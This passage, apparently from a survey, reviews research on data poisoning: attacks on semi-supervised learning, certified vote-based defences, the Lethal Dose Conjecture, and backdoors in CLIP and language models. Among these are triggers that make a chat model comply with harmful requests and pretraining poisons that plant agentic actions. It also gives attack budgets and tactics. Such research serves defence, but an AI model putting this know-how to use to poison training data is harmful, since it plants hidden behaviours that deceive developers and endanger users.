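Rose and colleagues found that the number of poisons a group required was strongly correlated with this difference in clean loss, but not with the group's size or the clean classifier's accuracy or loss on it. For example, two groups of similar size were both classified perfectly and were about equally far from the decision boundary, but one required half as many poisons as the other.

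The same pattern held on census data with 15,682 training examples and 57 features. Misclassifying low earners who had never married took 1,490 poisons, equal to 9.5% of the training set, while misclassifying divorced low earners in craft and repair jobs took 281, or 1.8%. The clean classifier had labelled everyone in both groups correctly. In some comparisons, a group was easier to attack if many people fitting the same description were high earners, since their labels already pushed the classifier toward the error the attacker wanted. But groups with similar shares of high earners still differed widely in how hard they were to attack.

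These experiments measure how strongly the clean data resists poisoning more directly than the neural network experiments do. In a linear classifier, however, every example that would be misclassified along with the group contributes to that resistance, no matter how far away it is. Counting the examples near the target can therefore be misleading, as it is when a distant poison moves the boundary.

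The lack of correlation with group size doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that small groups resist poison, because the two experiments measure different things. Rose and colleagues count the poisons needed to reach a fixed level of damage, and they let the attacker place them anywhere. In *Fragile Giants*, the poisons are all members of the group and their number shrinks with its size, so a small group gets very few.

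### A path of unlabelled images

The attacker can also make the classifier itself spread a wrong label. In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels a small part of the training data, and the network predicts labels for the rest. When the network predicts an image's label with high confidence, it trains on that prediction as if it were the true label. Similar images then tend to get the same label, so labels spread from the few that the developer supplied.

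Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, used this to attack a single known image. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a plane labelled "frog". He picks a labelled frog from the training set and blends it with the plane in different proportions:

blend = (1 − α) × frog + α × plane

At α = 0 the blend is the frog, and at α = 1 it is the plane. Carlini adds a series of these blends, including the plane itself, to the unlabelled data. The network learns to classify the frog early, labels the nearest blend "frog", trains on that label and repeats the process with the next blend. In a run that he followed closely, the network recognised the labelled image after about ten passes through the data and began misclassifying the target around the eightieth.

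On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1% allows about 50 blends. Carlini tested this budget and larger ones on three datasets with MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch, which were among the most accurate methods at the time. Across eight attempts for nearly every combination, the attack succeeded 67% of the time at 0.1%, 81% at 0.2% and 91% at 0.5%. FixMatch, the most accurate of the three, was also the most vulnerable, with seven successes out of eight on CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget. Every model kept its normal accuracy on other images.

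The gradient matching attacks on CIFAR-10 used ten times that share, but their poisoned images had to be correctly labelled, so they could not include the target itself labelled "frog". Unlabelled data have no labels to check, so Carlini could include the plane itself. The developer had also labelled only 40 CIFAR-10 images, so most of the feature space had no verified labels.

The experiments varied both the number and spacing of the blends. The table below gives the number of successes out of eight for FixMatch on CIFAR-10.

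| Density of blends at α | 0.1% (about 50) | 0.2% (about 100) | 0.5% (about 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − α)², very few near the target | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| α, very few near the labelled image | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Even | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 − α | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.5 − α | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The best of the eleven spacings puts three times as many blends near the labelled image as near the target. With 50 blends, it leaves about three in the last tenth of the path. The spacing in the top row leaves almost none there, and the wrong label typically stopped about nine-tenths of the way along. With the spacing in the second row, the label usually stopped near the start, but it reached the target whenever it passed the first quarter. Eight attempts are enough to distinguish zero successes from seven, but too few to distinguish four from seven with any confidence.

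The attacker therefore needs enough blends to leave no large gap anywhere on the path. Adding more blends makes up for poor spacing because it narrows the gaps. Splitting the same number of blends over several paths from different labelled images always worked worse than using one path. Every attack had one target, so these tests directly show how the density of poison in one narrow strip of feature space affects an attack, but not how much poison would lower overall accuracy.

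Adding clean labelled data gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, with 0.1% poison, increasing the number of labelled images from 40 to 4,000 reduced the number of successful attacks from five to one for MixMatch and from five to two for UDA, but it stayed at seven for FixMatch. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the success rate hardly changed for any method. If clean labels near the target protect against the poison, a hundred times as many labels should probably have helped more consistently. However, the extra labels were spread over the whole dataset, and Carlini didn't count how many fell near each target or path.

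The attack's success also varied a great deal with the choice of target and labelled starting image. Carlini paired 40 starting images with 40 targets and trained a network for each of the 1,600 pairs, using half the unlabelled data and a shorter training run to save time. About half of the attacks succeeded. Some targets almost always got the wrong label and others almost never did, and some starting images worked for nearly any target. He couldn't explain the differences or predict which images would make an attack easy.

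An attacker who knows a labelled image needs much less poison. Without one, he must start from an image whose label the network has to predict, and a blend midway between that image and the target may get a third label, which then spreads towards both. Carlini added extra paths to help the network label the starting image correctly. With 1% poison, the target still got the intended label only about half the time, though it was always misclassified.

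A defence that Carlini built gives more direct evidence that the poison acts locally. After each pass through the data, it records how the network's prediction for every unlabelled image has changed, then searches for images whose changes closely follow those of a few others one pass earlier. This can reveal the blends because they depend mainly on their neighbours along the path, while ordinary images depend on many others at once. In the CIFAR-10 run he describes in most detail, the average difference between an image's changes and those of its five closest matches was about 0.02 for clean images and 0.00003 for blends, so the defence could separate them completely.

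## Certified limits: how many poisons a vote can absorb

A vote among whole neural networks can also protect predictions, as a vote among neighbouring examples does. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each and takes a vote, following the same scheme as Hanneke and colleagues' theoretical learner. An added example lands in only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

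The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. If they assigned images to parts in rotation, adding one image at the front would shift all the others into different parts and could change every network. They also put the images in each part in a fixed order and fix the random numbers used in training, because the proof requires an unchanged part to produce the same network every time.

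Suppose there are 250 parts and, for one test photograph, 140 networks vote "dog", 60 vote "cat" and the other 50 spread their votes over other labels. The attacker does best by turning dog votes into cat votes, since each one narrows the gap of 80 by two. After 39 additions the count is at worst 101 to 99, and the answer is still "dog". After 40 it could be 100 to 100. Levine and Feizi settle ties by a fixed numbering of the labels, so a tie changes the answer only if "cat" has the lower number. In general, the number of additions that a prediction is certain to survive is

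(votes for the winner − votes for the strongest rival − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if it doesn't.

Removing an example also affects one part. Altering or relabelling an example counts as a removal plus an addition, which may affect two parts, so the same photograph is safe against only 19 such changes.

The proof assumes that a single poison gives the attacker full control of the network trained on the part containing it. This is plausible when the attacker targets one chosen input. With 250 parts, each network trains on only about 200 CIFAR-10 images, and feature collision needed one poison among 1,801 images when the feature extractor was frozen. The attacker can also choose which part a poison lands in by adjusting a few pixels.

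*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors. If the networks trained on clean data correctly classify a photograph that already carries the trigger, the same vote count determines how many poisons that prediction is guaranteed to survive.

### Certified numbers on images

Levine and Feizi trained these ensembles on clean data and counted the votes on each test image. The last column below gives the largest number of additions or removals that still leaves at least half of the test images certain to be classified correctly. The traffic sign dataset is from Germany and has 43 classes and 39,209 training images.

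| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

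On MNIST, 509 images are 0.85% of the training set, while on CIFAR-10, nine images are 0.018%. The limits differ because a network can learn more from a small part of MNIST than from a small part of CIFAR-10. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST network trains on about 20 digits and still classifies half the test set correctly. A CIFAR-10 network trained on 200 photographs gets about a third right, so the votes are spread across more classes and the winning margins are small. Using more parts raises the maximum number of poisons the vote could tolerate, which is at most k/2 for k networks, but it also makes each network less accurate. With 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without poisoning.

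The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Ordinary networks reach about 99% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, though some of the CIFAR-10 gap is due to Levine and Feizi's older network design. The certificates apply only to the vote, so they don't show that a single network trained on all of CIFAR-10 would withstand nine poisons.

The guarantees are much stronger against an attacker who can only change labels. Because the images can then be trusted, all the networks can share a feature extractor trained on the whole set without labels, and each needs only a few labels to learn to classify. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, each network gets about 50 labels and reaches 75.8% accuracy alone. The vote reaches 89.0%, and it is certain to stay correct on half of the test images after up to 392 label changes. A specialised version for telling 1s from 7s reached 95.5% accuracy, and every correct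 prediction was certain to stay correct with up to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels (46%) changed.

Two later methods certify robustness to more poisons with the same training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced one that uses each example in several networks, following a fixed pattern. One poison then reaches several networks, but there are more networks in total, and the attacker can reach them only in the combinations the pattern allows. Some of these combinations include networks that already vote as the attacker wants.

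*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the networks that voted for neither of the top two labels. In a second round, every network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If 35 of the 50 such networks in the dog example prefer "dog" and 15 prefer "cat", the count becomes 175 to 75, and a tie in that round takes 50 additions instead of 40. The attacker might instead get a different label into the second round or eliminate "dog" in the first, so the certificate has to allow for whichever route requires the fewest additions.

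Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy, the share of test images guaranteed to stay correctly classified at a given poisoning budget, by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the traffic signs. With extra training for the individual networks, Rezaei and colleagues gained up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation alone. They described this as the best result of its kind at the time.

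### One poisoned set against every input

A developer defending against a targeted attacker needs a certificate for each input. Levine and Feizi point out that their certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could use his whole budget afresh on each test image. An indiscriminate attacker must use one poisoned set for all of them, so the number of uncertified images is a valid but overly high limit on the damage he can do.

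Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, illustrate this with three networks and three images. Each network gets a different image wrong, so every image has two correct votes and one wrong one. An attacker who can corrupt one network can flip any image he likes by corrupting one of the two networks that get it right, so none of the images has a certificate. But whichever network he corrupts was already wrong on one image, and that image keeps its two correct votes, so he can flip at most two images at once.

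A collective certificate limits how many predictions one poisoned set can change. To calculate it, Chen and colleagues look for the choice of parts that would let the attacker change the most predictions. The exact problem is too hard to solve for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so they divide the test set into batches, calculate a limit on the damage to each batch and add up the limits. Adding them again assumes that the attacker can use a different poisoned set for each batch, so the real gap may be wider than the one below.

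| Parts | Images added | Predictions that may change, certified one by one | Predictions that may change, certified together | Guaranteed accuracy, one by one | Guaranteed accuracy, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2,732 | 2,146 | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 4,680 | 4,088 | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 2,315 | 1,863 | 54.0% | 55.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 4,038 | 3,531 | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 6,496 | 5,965 | 30.1% | 33.4% |

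Both columns of each pair describe the same networks, which train on separate parts of the training data as in Levine and Feizi's method. With 50 parts and five added images, the one-by-one count overstates the possible damage by 586 predictions, or about a fifth. With 100 parts and 20 added images, it overstates the damage by 8%. Chen and colleagues explain that the number of possible attacks grows very quickly as the attacker can add more images, which makes it more likely that some single attack breaks most of the breakable predictions.

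The gap was widest on a small task, predicting whether the price of electricity will rise or fall, where they could solve the problem exactly. With 20 parts and one added example, 142 of 10,000 predictions lacked a certificate, but no single addition could change more than 85 of them.

These gaps are much smaller than the difference between targeted and indiscriminate attacks on real networks, mainly because the certificate assumes that one poison gives the attacker control of a network's predictions on every input. With 50 parts, 26 poisons (0.05% of the training set) can reach a majority of the networks, so the certificate cannot rule out changes to all 10,000 predictions. Gradient Canceling used 40 times as many poisons on an ordinary ResNet-18 and caused only about 1,370 extra errors.

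One poisoned image among 1,000 might flip a network's vote on a chosen photograph, but it is very unlikely to determine the network's votes on the other 9,999. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how the individual networks behave and that better certificates could use this information. Until someone develops them, collective certificates can't show how much poison it takes to lower overall accuracy.

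### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand for a given target input. Let N be the size of the training set, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner classifies the target correctly with a set probability, such as 90%. According to the conjecture, an attacker who knows the clean data's distribution can reduce any learner to guessing on the target by adding and removing, on average, on the order of N/n examples.

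We can think of the training set as N/n batches, each just large enough for a classifier to learn the right answer from it. If there are 50,000 examples and n is 1,000, there are 50 batches, and an attacker who can spoil a batch with one poison needs on the order of 50 poisons. If n is 100, the attacker needs about ten times as many.

The conjecture treats each target separately. Among handwritten digits, in Wang and colleagues' example, a 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9 and so should take more poison to misclassify. The conjecture's n reflects "the clean data around the target" more loosely than a count of neighbours would, because n is small whenever the right label is easy to infer, even from distant examples. The dη bound has a similar form, but its d is the same for every target.

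Gao and colleagues used a learner inspired by Levine and Feizi's vote to prove their result about poisoning budgets that grow more slowly than the training set. The conjecture would refine that result by specifying that the best possible defence fails at a poisoned share of about 1/n. An ordinary network may fail at a much smaller share, so experiments in which a nearly fixed number of poisons is enough do not contradict the conjecture.

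### Matching clusters to labels

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for some simple tasks. In one of them, a perfect feature extractor sorts the inputs into k clusters, and the learner only has to match each cluster to one of k labels. Each training example comes from a random cluster and has the correct label. The learner must treat all labels symmetrically, so swapping two labels throughout the training data must also swap its probabilities of predicting them.

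The learner is stuck if the training set contains no example of the target's cluster and no example of some other cluster. Two labels are then missing, nothing in the data distinguishes them, and the learner can be right at most half the time. For any particular pair of clusters, the chance that n examples miss both is (1 − 2/k)ⁿ, so the learner's accuracy on the target is at most

1 − ½ × (1 − 2/k)ⁿ

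With 100 clusters, reaching 90% takes at least 80 examples. It takes no more than 230, because by then the chance of having seen the target's cluster is 90%. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of clusters, k.

The attacker picks a label that the learner, trained on clean data, would give the target with probability at most 1/k. Such a label must exist if the learner usually gets the target right. The attacker then swaps that label with the correct one throughout the training set. By the no-preferences rule, the learner's chance of giving the correct label falls to 1/k or less. The swap relabels two clusters, or about 2N/k examples, which is 200 out of 10,000 when k is 100. So the amount of clean data required grows with k and the share of poison required shrinks in proportion to 1/k, as the conjecture predicts. The 200 relabellings are enough but perhaps not the minimum, since splitting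 the two labels evenly within each cluster would already give the learner no basis for choosing between them.

Wang and colleagues also prove the conjecture for a task like the one with independent regions, where the learner can only memorise. With m equally common inputs, the learner needs on the order of m examples, and the attacker can erase all the evidence about the target input by deleting about N/m training examples.

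### Bell curves and nearly tied targets

The paper's most realistic case has k classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points around an unknown centre, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A target's correct label is the class with the nearest centre. The attacker therefore wants to make the second-nearest class look nearest, which means shifting its cloud towards the target by slightly more than the difference between the target's distances to the two centres.

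He doesn't have to move every example in the class. The old cloud and the shifted one overlap, and he can leave the examples in the overlap where they are. The share he must move is the total variation distance between the two clouds, written Δ, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the difference in distance is 0.5, Δ is about 20%. With ten classes and 50,000 training examples, he would move about 990 of the class's 5,000 examples, or 2% of the whole set. If the target is nearly midway, with a difference of 0.1, Δ is 4% and he needs about 200. (The paper's own formula for Δ leaves out a factor of one half in the distance, which would roughly double these counts.)

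This attack needs a share of about Δ/k. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples, and they conclude that the two results together confirm the conjecture. But the learner needs more than this minimum when the target is nearly tied. Locating a centre to within a small distance s takes on the order of 1/s² examples from the class, while the proven minimum grows only as 1/s. N/n is then much smaller than the number of examples their attack changes, so the two results don't prove the conjecture for these targets.

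A slightly biased coin shows that the problem lies in the conjecture as well as the proof. Suppose the coin lands heads 51% of the time. A learner needs about 4,100 clean tosses to identify the more likely side 90% of the time, so with a million tosses N/n is about 244. But a million tosses would give about 510,000 heads, so an attacker would have to change about 10,000 of them to reverse a plain majority vote over all the tosses, or about 5,000 on average if the attack needs to succeed only half the time. The discrepancy grows as the coin gets closer to fair.

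This happens because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so detecting a small bias takes a very large sample, but each poison shifts the average by only a fixed amount. Therefore, no single constant can make the N/n rule hold for every task with noisy labels. The proofs for matching and memorising are unaffected because their labels contain no noise. For ordinary photographs, whose labels are mostly unambiguous, the conjecture remains plausible but unproved, and the constant is unknown.

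### Stronger guarantees from learners that need less data

If the conjecture holds for a task, Levine and Feizi's vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The developer gives each part n examples, just enough for the most data-efficient learner, which makes N/n parts. If 60% of the networks vote for the right label and 20% for the strongest rival, the vote tolerates about a fifth as many poisons as there are parts. With 50,000 examples and n = 1,000, there are 50 parts, so the vote tolerates about ten poisons. In the coin task, by contrast, a vote among 244 groups would tolerate only about 100 poisons, far fewer than the plain majority would.

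If a learner needs half as much data, the training set can be split into twice as many parts, so the vote should tolerate about twice as much poison. Wang and colleagues tested this with existing data augmentation policies, which show the network randomly altered copies of each training image. The augmented networks matched the accuracy of the original ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of parts accordingly, the vote tolerated roughly twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

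Some of the gain may have come from longer training, since the augmented networks trained for 600 or 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200. They also used a lower learning rate and smaller batches. The experiment also does not test the central claim, that no other defence can do much better, because more votes with the same margins produce larger certificates whether or not the conjecture is true.

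On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour vote that Jia and colleagues certified tolerated much more poison than Levine and Feizi's method when the developer could accept low accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage, which looked like a counterexample, to a learner that needs less data to reach that accuracy rather than to a better way of resisting poison. The nearest-neighbour vote compares images by a fixed description of their edges and outlines, which no poison can alter. Wang and colleagues built a learner on the same description that takes a majority vote among the training images within a set distance of the input, and abstains if there are none. When they split the data and let these learners vote, the result was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.

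## Very large training sets: a fixed number or a fixed share of poison

If clean data dilutes poison, an attacker has to corrupt a fixed share of the training set, so he needs more poisons as the set grows. At a share of 0.1%, he would need 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 but 3,000 in a collection of three million. Without dilution, 50 might be enough for both. Experiments on models trained on millions of captioned images or billions of words can help show which is true.

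### Three poisoned images among three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images gathered from the web. CLIP uses one network to turn an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a photograph, the developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and picks the class whose list is most similar to the photograph's.

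For the targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis picked a photograph and one of 1,000 classes at random. The poisons were copies of the photograph with captions describing the chosen class. With three poisons among three million captioned images (0.0001%), the attack succeeded 40% of the time. They trained 32 models and attacked several targets in each, so each training set contained more poisons in total than the three for any one target.

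On a different collection of 15 million images, 15 poisons succeeded only 20% of the time. The poisoning rate was again 0.0001%, so the success rate should have been about the same if only the share mattered, and higher if only the number mattered. But the collections differ in more than size, and with 32 models the standard errors are 7 to 9 percentage points, so the comparison is inconclusive.

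Three poisoned examples can be enough partly because the developer doesn't check whether captions match their images. The attacker can therefore pair the target image itself with a false caption, just as he could mislabel it if he controlled an ordinary classifier's training labels.

A backdoor took about a hundred times as many poisons as a targeted attack. Carlini and Terzis put a small square patch on 300 images (0.01% of the training set) and gave them captions for the wrong class. The models then put new images with the patch in that class about half the time. The backdoor probably needs more poisons because the model has to learn to follow the patch whatever else the image shows, while a targeted attack only requires it to memorise one photograph.

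They then kept the number of poisons fixed and varied the size of the training set. To save computing time, they measured the backdoor's strength by how much more similar two images became to the model when both carried the patch. With 300 poisons, the backdoor was about as strong in a training set of three million images as in one of 50,000, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, it stayed strong up to one million images but weakened at two and three million.

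*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also reports more success with targeted attacks when the training set had one million images than when it had three million, though part of the difference comes from how successes were counted.

### 250 documents at every model size

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers usually train larger models on more text, often about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier research on poisoning this text assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment.

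Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The last column below shows how many poisoned documents the attacker would need to keep the same share as in the smallest model's training data.

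| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The models also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

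The attack made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict. They regarded an increase of 50 as a clear sign of success, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally, so the attack didn't lower their general quality or cause an error on an unaltered input. The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple backdoor.

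Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned examples still mattered much more than their share of the training data, though the test covered only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

In another test, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from three different points. By the last point, the model had seen about four times as much clean text as by the first. At each point, four batches containing only poison were enough to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger.

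Poisons were more effective when spread across many batches than when packed into a few. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison, and each batch provides only one step, however many poisons it contains. If so, adding clean batches between the poisoned ones would weaken the attack only slightly, as long as those batches don't reverse what the model has learned about the trigger.

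### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned chat models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisons needed. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German. For training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took 50 to 90 poisons to push the success rate above 80%. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

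To check that only the trigger activated the backdoor, they tested the Llama models without the trigger and with similar-looking phrases. One model trained on 100 poisons among 1,000 examples complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all of them without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar phrase. Its accuracy on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but that of a model fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%, so the drop probably came from the fine-tuning itself.

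In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues enlarged the training set with harmless questions and answers, while keeping the number of refusals of harmful requests in the clean data equal to the number of poisons. The experiment therefore tests whether mostly unrelated data dilutes the poison, but not whether a hundred times as many refusals would.

They fitted formulas to the results and estimated that, in fine-tuning, the number of poisons needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the training set. By their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth. They caution that different formulas could fit the same data. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its value had a much larger effect, raising the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90.

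Clean data had a much larger effect when it came after the poison. When all the poison came at the start, further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate on Llama to almost zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 examples that directly countered the German backdoor, by pairing German questions with English answers, brought its success rate below 30%.

### Why extra clean data may not outweigh the poison

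The simplest explanation is that clean data hardly ever contain the trigger, so there is nothing to outweigh the poison there. Suppose there are m poisoned examples with the trigger, and a fraction q of the N clean examples also contain it. A model that learned exactly how often each answer follows the trigger would give the attacker's answer with probability

m / (m + q × N)

If q is zero, this probability is 100% however large N is. If one clean example in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probability with 250 poisons is 71% when there are ten million clean examples and 2.4% when there are a billion. An attacker would therefore need a fixed number of poisons if the trigger never occurs in clean data, and a fixed share of the training set if it does.

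Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, derive a more general version of this formula for image classifiers. Their version implies that poison dominates the prediction where clean examples are scarce. They assume an ideal classifier that learns the exact probabilities, which real training doesn't produce. If q were zero, one poisoned example would be enough for such a classifier, but 100 poisoned documents weren't enough for the language models. The formula can explain why more clean data makes little difference, but not why the minimum number of poisoned documents lies between 100 and 250.

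This explanation of Souly and colleagues' results is an inference, because they didn't vary how often the clean text contained the trigger. But it fits the image benchmark, where the same number of poisons succeeded much less often in a larger training set, which contains more clean images that resemble the target.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test in *Homeopathic Learning*, where they found that clean data without the trigger can even make poison stronger. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled "7", together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the share rose to 60.5%. The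 network almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can't tell which of the two goes with the label "7". The added images show that it isn't the digit. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that penalises large weights. In a simplified version, the digit has weight a and the patch has weight b, and training minimises

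P × (1 − a − b)² + C × a² + λ × (a² + b²)

where P is the number of poisons, C the number of clean images of the same digits, and λ the strength of the penalty. With 500 poisons, no such clean images and λ = 1, the two weights are equal, at about 0.5 each. With 9,000 clean images, a falls almost to zero and b rises to 0.998. The patch alone is then enough to produce nearly the full effect.

Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters. Training on 5,000 poisons alone had no visible effect, but when they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model showed the unwanted behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor, and a minimum number of poisons was still necessary. When they removed the trigger from the poisons, the effect disappeared.

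This supports the idea that clean data counteract poison only where the two resemble each other. Adding clean examples that contain the trigger, then checking whether the number of poisons needed grows with N, would test the idea more directly. The explanation is incomplete, however, because the clean German questions weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo without containing the trigger.

### Behaviours that need more than 250 poisons

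Two studies from 2026 suggest that the number of poisons needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to take an unwanted action after a trigger, and found that success depended on the number of poisons, not their share. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up nearly half the training set. When the poisons outnumbered the clean examples, the model often misbehaved without the trigger too. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so the study tested dilution over a narrower range than Souly and colleagues did.

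Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a harder case. They poisoned the text on which a model first trains, then tested whether an unwanted action survived several later stages of clean training. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the action. With 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents, and a trigger string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts for a four-billion-parameter model. In a single run with 2,500 documents, it succeeded on 1.4%, so ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed can have very little effect on a harder task. All the models trained on about 100 billion tokens, so these results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters.

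With a trigger that can occur in ordinary text, 0.1% poison succeeded on 92.7% of prompts. This trigger did no worse than the unusual string, even though it is less rare. But Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers in different kinds of prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

Data collection and filtering also affect how much material an attacker has to plant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of comments planted on web pages would reach a training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take about 190,000 pages, and the paper gives a range of 100,000 to one million. This makes the attack more work but doesn't change how many poisoned documents the training set must contain. The paper considers posting that many comments feasible with automation.

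### The best possible defence, and a general loss of quality

According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the number of poisoned samples that the best possible defence can tolerate grows with the training set size, N. Souly and colleagues instead trained a single model on all the data, as developers ordinarily do.

A general loss of quality seems to depend much more on the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of models trained without poison. The relative increase was approximately

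C × ε^a

where ε is the share of poison and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the attacker plants m poisons among N examples, ε is m/N, so adding clean data reduces the damage.

Under standard smoothness assumptions, a should be 2, because a small share of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum of the loss, the damage grows with the square of that distance. If a is 2, ten times as much clean data would reduce the damage from a fixed number of poisons a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and both a and C changed with model size and the length of training, so the formula can't predict the exact damage in a much larger training run. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies did, because they were measuring overall damage.
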